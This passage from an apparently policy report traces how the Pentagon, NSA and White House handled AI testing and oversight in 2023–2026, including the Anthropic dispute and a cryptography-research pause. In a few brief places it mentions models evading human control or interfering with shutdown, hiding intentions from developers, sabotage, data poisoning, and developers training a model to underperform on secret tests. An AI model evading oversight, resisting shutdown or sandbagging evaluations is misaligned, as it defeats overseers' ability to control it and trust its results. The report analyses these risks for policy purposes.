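Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO in August 2023 to study generative AI, which produces text, images or software code on request. Biden signed the 2023 executive order more than two months later, so the dates suggest that the department acted on its own initiative. Hicks told the task force to speed up promising projects, connect scattered ones, evaluate possible solutions, teach responsible use, and coordinate with industry, universities and allies. The department was claiming responsibility for adopting the technology and for addressing the narrower harms that adoption might cause.

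The task force began by asking the rest of the department for proposed uses and received about 180, DefenseScoop reported. Over a year, the staff analysed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas in two broad groups, one of them warfighting, according to a later DefenseScoop story.

Many of the proposals were mundane. Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024) describes one for software that would summarise an employee's email so that the employee need not read every message. Lugo, the task force's mission commander, was interested in tools that could run in the background unnoticed. He also wanted to find the "blind spots" that could undermine such tools. These aims conflict, because people are less likely to catch mistakes made by software they don't notice.

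CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (December 2024) names four technical problems with generative AI: models hallucinate, or state false things confidently; nobody can fully explain their answers; they have security weaknesses; and methods for testing them are limited. The task force concluded that leaders should use generative AI only where it suited the job, and that users in safety-critical work had to understand its limits first. It also found that the department was short of computing power and technical staff, and that purchasing rules written for hardware caused delays.

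Based on those findings, the CDAO recommended putting testers into pilot projects and expanding the department's own secure chatbots, so that employees would not type sensitive material into commercial ones. It also recommended more research on "classification by aggregation", in which harmless facts become secret when combined, because a language model can combine them very quickly. The summary mentions frontier models once, in a recommendation that the department should be able to license them. It cites the 2024 memorandum for Biden's encouragement to use AI, but not for how he divided the work of testing it.

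This was a fair reading of the task force's job, which was to help the department use generative AI. But the staff had access to military expertise and spent over a year examining language models, and their public summary does not address whether such models could help an attacker make a weapon. If anyone in the department's AI office wanted the department to take on that question, this was a good opportunity to ask for it.

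The task force recommended its own closure, and in December 2024 the department replaced it with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, run by the CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit. Plumb told reporters that the earlier work had identified uses and customers, so the new cell could begin purchases and build test environments, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* put the cell's funding at about $100 million across fiscal years 2024 and 2025. That was about five times what Congress gave the NIST institute over the same two years.

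### What safety meant

The Defense Department calls its approach to AI safety Responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviews the history of this approach. It begins with the ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. A 2021 memorandum turned them into six priorities, and a 2022 plan turned those into 64 tasks. The stated goal throughout was to make AI trustworthy so that the armed forces would adopt it sooner. Officials from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and by "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers".

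The department treats safety as a property of its own equipment, judged by whether the user can trust it. This is sensible, because a pilot who distrusts a targeting system will switch it off. But a model that gives soldiers accurate answers, protects their data and never fails in the field could pass every test of this kind and still be willing to explain to a stranger how to grow a dangerous pathogen, which would alarm the NIST institute's testers.

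Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), cites a congressional analyst's view that this does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A commander could study the surroundings and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials can waive the approval process when there is an urgent military need, though Congress now requires the department to report each waiver within 30 days.

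In December 2025, Congress ordered the department to write a security framework to protect its AI systems against insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the material used to train a model. Such protections would make it harder to steal or sabotage a frontier model that the department had bought, but they would not measure how dangerous the model was.

Some passages come closer to frontier risk. One of the 2020 principles requires AI to be "governable", so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. Officials wrote this more than three years before Biden mentioned AI evading human control in the 2023 executive order. The principle covers a basic form of loss of control, but only in systems the department has deployed, and it assumes that a system will not interfere with the switch.

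Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 refers to the problem more directly. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth as writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This shows that the department's leaders knew by then that models might not reflect human goals, and chose to accept the risk. According to GAO, the strategy also redefined Responsible AI to involve models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

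The department's research is better evidence of a wider interest. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme on AI systems that could explain their outputs, without a presidential order to study frontier models, which did not yet exist in their present form. The Action Plan later named DARPA to lead work on interpretability and control.

Individual officials also thought about very advanced AI, often as a contest with China. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a former member of the department's leadership recalls watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech in 2018, noticing a book about machine learning on the shelf behind him, and taking it as a sign of what was at stake. This is one person's later recollection, not a statement of policy, but it fits a department that worried more about who would have the technology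 than about how it might go wrong.

The department assigned few staff even to its own version of safety. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Responsible AI office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts in February 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to GAO findings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The lapse began before Trump took office, so the change of President can't fully explain it. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's role and to address the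 staff shortage.

### A committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress pushed the department to look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people at any mental task. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee in the department (U.S. Senate, 2025). The annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the department to set up such a committee, named the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. There is no public sign that the department asked for it.

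The committee's members are very senior. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which names 13 officials. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. The Under Secretary for Policy, who helps to approve autonomous weapons, is missing from the list, though the Secretary may add representatives from other offices. Congress gave the committee six jobs:

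- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI, and for reducing their risks
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to new chip designs
- assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are trying to build AGI
- work out how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect commanders
- plan for cautious adoption, with limits that preserve human decisions, an assessment of people's ability to override AI, and estimates of the money and staff required
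- prepare defences against an adversary's use of advanced AI

The first job covers only systems more advanced than any that exist. Read literally, this limit excludes a system from the policy as soon as someone builds it, which is just when the department might want to use it. Congress presumably wanted officials to plan one generation ahead.

The fifth job is the closest any law has come to assigning the department's leaders work on loss of control. It covers AI that the department adopts, while the sixth covers AI in enemy hands. Neither clearly covers an American company's model that escapes during the company's tests. Congress ordered the work, so it is not evidence against Halperin's prediction about loss of control.

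The provision gave the committee no staff or budget. The committee had to be set up by 1 April 2026 and must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public, and its mandate expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before reporting. They also expected its busy members to be tempted to send subordinates, who could meet the legal requirements without addressing the hard disagreements.

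In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days, according to Basumallik and colleagues. In his letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he stressed the committee's importance for competition with China. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reported that he wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI and find out what sabotage of frontier models might look like. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed or had met. The department did not have to announce either, so the committee may have met in private. Its report was not due until early December 2026.

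The same act required a second group, led by the head of the CDAO, to design a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses. The group must finish its framework by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it is past the research stage and at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The definition could exclude a targeting tool with 40 trained operators but include a program for booking travel.

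### The contracts and the quarrel with Anthropic

In July 2025 the CDAO announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts made the department a customer of four of the companies whose models the NIST institute was supposed to test. In May 2026 the department announced further agreements to put companies' AI on its classified networks. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites these agreements in a letter to the department about its AI contracts.

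By then the department had fallen out with Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a later court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

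On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department bar a product from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered everyone to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

The reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who supervises the CDAO. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses of Claude and its ability to change the model's safeguards and weights. He also described an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connected the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the episode had made him doubt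 whether the company would keep its software working.

All these reasons concern the supplier's power over a tool the military depended on. Michael did not argue that Claude would help terrorists or pursue aims of its own. The department wanted to decide for itself how the model could be used, and to be sure that no outsider could change or withdraw it during an operation. That was reasonable for a military to want, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, and the department could have bought a rival's model without declaring the company a danger. One of the two limits also concerned human judgment over lethal force, on which the department had its own directive.

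The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts:

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation set aside | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Definition of supply chain risk | Narrower | Broader, with no need for a bad motive |

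Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She saw no sound reason to think the company would sabotage its model. She called the supply chain risk designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

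The appeals court case depended on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that they did not matter. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law was about sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

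The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin thought officials were punishing a critic, while the D.C. majority thought the officials had excluded a company that refused an essential contract term. If Lin is right, the designation is poor evidence of what the department wanted from AI suppliers. Hegseth's January instruction is better evidence, because it applied to AI contracts in general and came weeks before his meeting with Amodei.

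It is less certain that this was the department's preference rather than the White House's. A political appointee made the designation, and the President could have stopped it. But *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report by Gold, describes the department as taking its own path. According to Gold, Anthropic worked closely with the White House during the litigation, and Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat. Hegseth, however, denied Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June and celebrated the appeals court's ruling in September. This fits Wilson's account of executives defending their organisations against outside constraint, although here the constraint came from a supplier rather than Congress or a rival agency.

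Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force in the meantime.

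## The National Security Agency and the 2026 contest over testing

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the networks that carry the government's secrets. In 2023 the agency began advising others on how to keep AI systems secure. In 2026 President Trump gave its director the power to decide which companies' models were dangerously good at hacking, after a dispute in which the Commerce Department had argued for civilian testing.

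### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, announced its AI Security Center on 28 September 2023. The announcement came 32 days before Biden signed the 2023 executive order, so the centre counts as a claim by date. Matishak, in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, reported that an internal study had found a "clear need" for work on AI security. Nakasone also thought the NSA had a particular duty to do this work because it oversees the protection of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. He put the centre inside an existing NSA unit that works with private companies, but did not say who would lead the centre or how large it might become.

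The AI Security Center was to help national security agencies and defence contractors adopt AI safely by developing best practices, evaluation methods and ways of assessing risk. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) quotes Nakasone's definition of AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A system might learn the wrong thing if an enemy added false examples to its training data, do the wrong thing if a doctored image made it mistake a tank for a lorry, or reveal the wrong thing if an outsider persuaded it to disclose secrets. Nakasone also wanted to stop foreign governments from stealing American AI.

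This was a narrower task than judging what a model can do. If a criminal pays for access to a model and uses it to find a working route into a hospital's network, nobody has corrupted, tricked or stolen the model. "Doing the wrong thing" could be read broadly to include helping criminals, or even acting against an operator's wishes, but Nakasone was talking about adversaries who would exploit weaknesses in American systems. Theft was the part of his definition closest to frontier risk, because a stolen frontier model would keep all its abilities.

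The centre's early advice was similarly limited. In April 2024 it published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance advised organisations installing AI systems built by someone else to check that nobody had altered the model's files, restrict access to its weights, and test the system again after updates. An organisation could do all this without finding out whether the model was good at hacking.

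### From protecting models to testing them

The task grew in October 2024, when Biden directed the NSA in a memorandum to use the centre for classified tests of how far models could aid offensive cyber operations. A former federal official told CyberScoop that when intelligence agencies had looked at earlier models, the companies did "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected the models to do. By May 2026, the official said, agencies felt ready to examine models on their own.

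By then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made the tests seem urgent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company showed at launch that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the model found more than 10,000 flaws across every major operating system and web browser. These were "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others attacked it.

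The NSA's staff were qualified to judge such a model because they look for flaws in foreign computer systems and use them to spy, so they know which flaws would help a real attacker. Testing models for hacking ability was close to the agency's core mission, but testing them for their ability to help with pathogens, or for a tendency to deceive their operators, was not. The NIST institute had borrowed NSA specialists for cyber tests in 2024.

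### Three camps in the administration

Much of what is known about the spring 2026 contest comes from unnamed sources, who may have wanted their own side to look good. People involved described it to reporters as a "knife fight". The Next Web divides those involved into Commerce officials, national security officials and aides who sympathised with the industry.

The Commerce Department wanted testing to stay with its own institute, then called CAISI. Its officials argued that if intelligence agencies ran the evaluations, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would come to see safety testing as a weapon. They believed civilian testers could keep the industry's trust and still give the government an early look at new models. CAISI's record supported them, because five leading developers had voluntarily signed agreements with it by May. The prediction that companies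 would stop cooperating looks weaker in hindsight, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google later took sensitive discoveries to the NSA as well as to CAISI.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, advises the President on cybersecurity. His White House office reportedly proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the spy agencies. National security officials argued that a civilian standards body was the wrong place to evaluate a model that could carry out attacks by itself. Their argument has some merit, since testers can't compare a model's methods with the NSA's best ones without clearance to see them. But it applies mainly to cyberattacks and weapons, because intelligence agencies have no special knowledge of whether a model will obey its operators.

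The industry-minded aides opposed both plans because they thought any regulation risked slowing American companies down. The industry's allies in the administration lobbied against a planned executive order, arguing that it would copy Biden's approach. The comparison was strained, because Biden had required companies to file reports, while most accounts describe the planned scheme as voluntary. Still, a voluntary scheme run by powerful agencies can become hard to refuse, and later events suggest that this worry was reasonable.

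The dispute became visible on NIST's website when CAISI's 5 May announcement of new agreements with developers disappeared within days. The Next Web reported that staff were told to remove the page but not why. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cites one unnamed person who said the instruction came while the White House was working out its order. The removal was public, but the explanation for it depends on that one person. Removing the page also doesn't by itself cancel the agreements.

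### The draft that Trump would not sign

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of the order a few hours before it was due to be announced. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that he told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with countries such as China. This is one of the few parts of this account based on public statements by a decision-maker.

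Accounts of the draft conflict on an important point, which is whether it favoured the NSA or CAISI:

| | Draft, according to CyberScoop | Draft, according to The Next Web | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Classified evaluations by the NSA | Evaluations before release, with a formal mandate for CAISI | Classified benchmarking, with the main decision left to the NSA's director |
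| Government access | 90 days before public release | No period given | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Duties of developers | Voluntary | Reporting requirements | Voluntary |
| NIST | Helps define which models are covered | Its institute gets the mandate | Consulted |

CyberScoop's version is probably closer to the text Trump had. Several people told its reporter about a text that had circulated in the previous 24 hours, and one former official quoted in the story had seen the latest draft. The Next Web relayed a text that Axios had obtained and did not say how old it was. The order Trump signed twelve days later also closely resembles the one CyberScoop described, with classified testing, a role for the Treasury and a minor role for NIST.

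The Next Web may have been describing an earlier draft, since officials had worked on the order for months. In that case, Commerce lost its mandate during the drafting, and the postponement mainly helped the aides who wanted a narrower order overall. Or the account may be wrong. Nobody has published the drafts, so it is unclear when CAISI was dropped.

The institute's role shrank further after the signing. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the order into effect. The institute could still test models and share the results inside the government. The story, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identifies Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction and describes the order as a win for him and Treasury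 Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that a new group was being given work that CAISI already did.

In the reply Gizmodo quotes, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and did not deny the instruction. The reports credit officials in the White House and the Treasury with the victory. They do not show NSA leaders campaigning for the work, so it is unclear whether the agency sought it or was simply given it.

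### What section 3 says about testing

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the rules on testing. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers could show new models to the government.

The three departments were the Treasury; Defense, acting through the NSA's director; and Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. NIST therefore had a right to comment on the design but did not lead any part of it. The order does not mention CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that the omission was "hard to ignore" and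 that people would ask whether the institute's role was shrinking or only changing.

The NSA's director has the most important power, which concerns the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department, but he makes the decision. NIST is not on this second list. The drafting is slightly unclear, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model has crossed it. Commentators have generally read it to mean both.

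The threshold measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent, or that hid its intentions from its developer, would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. The 2024 memorandum also covered chemical weapons and autonomous behaviour.

A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. These organisations would get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

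Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, although news reports often described it as the period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, government testers could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The signed order's 30 days therefore can't be compared directly with the draft's 90, although the government's time alone with a model clearly became shorter.

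Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. This is weaker than a general ban on licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and another section of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that agencies had to carry out the order with existing funds and that the order left unclear what resources the benchmarking would need. It also said a voluntary scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the period was too short to find a problem. Companies taking part would hand over sensitive details of their models, and a government system that held such details for several companies would attract spies.

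The government had already gone beyond voluntary cooperation at least once. According to the same analysis, dated 9 July, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The analysis gives this as an example of an approach that could affect how willingly companies comply with the order.

### Who checks the NSA

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen or a test is faulty, no outside expert can notice. The order also contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company that officials reject can't tell whether they treated it fairly.

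The Federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

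This would be an improvement, though the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The centres on the Federation's list already work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be checking an agency of one of their main customers. The department also has its own interests, since it buys AI from several developers and was fighting Anthropic in court. A company in a dispute with the department might reasonably want someone else to confirm the NSA's findings about its models.

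There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Some questions may draw on flaws that the NSA uses against foreign governments, and publishing the questions would lead those governments to fix the flaws. Even the threshold could be useful to a rival, since it would show how capable a model must be before American officials become concerned.

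These arguments do not justify keeping the rules for companies secret. Schools publish the syllabus while keeping exam questions secret. The government could likewise publish, without revealing its tests, how long it may keep a model, who may see it and how a developer can dispute a finding.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an official said that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so the agencies had apparently met their deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had required the benchmarking to be classified but had not required the framework to be secret.

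The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked the White House to release it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had shown it mainly to large companies and had largely left out the developers of open-source models. A developer who doesn't know the rules can't prepare for them, while a large rival who does can plan its launches around them. Open models are also a hard case for any system of early access, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

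In mid-October, Conner (2026) described the scheme as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The scheme left open, among other questions, which models it covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The second question affects Britain directly, because its AI institute tested models alongside the American one before their release in 2024.

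Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on what happens when a company refuses testing or fails it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article published on 6 December, is the best evidence. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, but did not name his sources, the models or the legal power that officials used.

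If VandeHei is right, officials can stop a release, which is the main practical effect of a licence. A company with no legal duty to comply may still have good reason to, since it may want government contracts and has seen what happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Companies can't easily challenge this pressure in court, because there may be no formal decision to challenge. VandeHei approved of the arrangement and called it "smart, proactive thinking".

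### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the other members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

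Clayton, a lawyer, had been in the post for only two months. ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) lists chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and US Attorney for the Southern District of New York among his earlier jobs. These gave him more experience of supervising companies than most intelligence chiefs have. But his new role was unusual. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that it put him in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economic policy, which are normally outside an intelligence director's work.

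The appointment gave the security camp part of what it had wanted in the spring. Cairncross's office had proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but Trump instead put the director in charge of a policy group. The NSA kept responsibility for the tests of hacking ability. VandeHei thought the agency's hidden work on AI had "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. This is an inference, and Trump may simply have trusted Clayton. Clayton does not control the NSA alone, because it is part of the Defense Department.

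Commerce had lost considerable influence since the spring. VandeHei called the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models for dangerous abilities. That claim is too broad, since the NIST institute and the Energy Department had both done such tests, but it is more plausible for codebreaking.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if the primes are large enough, no existing computer can recover them from the product. Anyone who found a shortcut could read private messages or forge digital signatures without stealing a key.

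In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google then told the NSA and the NIST institute that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

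Several news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked companies to stop this research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported in early December that the agency had made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Reuters reported that Google had also received the request, and dated Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request but was unsure whether every company had complied.

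On 2 December the government issued two warnings that were hard to reconcile. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said jointly that American companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA called them "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods built to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) lists eight large technology companies that supported the call the same day, including Google, Apple and Microsoft.

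Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on 5 December with a joint statement confirming that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Both said they would move their systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses.

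The statement confirmed the discoveries but did not announce a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role when he said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that officials were right to decide who sees what and when. His remarks make the reports more credible, although he did not describe a request from the NSA.

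Reuters' sources said that the NSA was also considering permanent rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies might have to limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and the NSA might see any important finding first. The agency had shown its proposals to the companies. If officials adopted the clearance rule, it would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

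A pause gives banks, hospitals and governments time to change their encryption before attackers learn its weaknesses. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the research from companies responsible for their own security. Independent security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that foreign companies would continue anyway, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Comparing these figures overstates the loss, because Anthropic had paused only one line of research, not the development of its models. But a Chinese laboratory that finds the same weaknesses is unlikely to warn American banks.

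The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, and a newly discovered weakness is useful for both. If it saw every discovery first, it could keep some to itself and delay the repairs. In this case it instead pressed everyone to change their encryption, sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. The rules would also cause trouble for the many foreign researchers at American AI companies. One of Reuters' sources warned that some could be forbidden to read their own work once the government classified it.

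The public text of the 2026 executive order assigns the NSA to measure models' abilities and arrange early access to them, but gives it no authority over companies' research. The request to pause therefore goes beyond that assignment and counts as a claim, unless the unpublished framework or a classified instruction called for it. The claim is also clearly within the agency's core mission of making and breaking codes, which its staff have done since 1952.

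As of 7 December, Reuters could not establish whether the government meant the proposals as formal requirements, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

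## Consumer and civil rights regulators, and a State Department report on extreme risks

Six months before Biden signed the 2023 executive order, four agencies that protect consumers, workers and tenants announced that they already had authority over AI. Agencies can make such claims quickly because they need no new law or money, and these four did so without taking on frontier risk, since they were concerned with narrower harms. By the time of their announcement, a State Department bureau that tries to stop the spread of weapons had hired consultants to study the most extreme dangers of AI, including loss of control. The consultants proposed a federal licensing agency in a report marked on the front as not representing the department's views. The bureau had the dangers studied without claiming authority over them.

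### The joint statement

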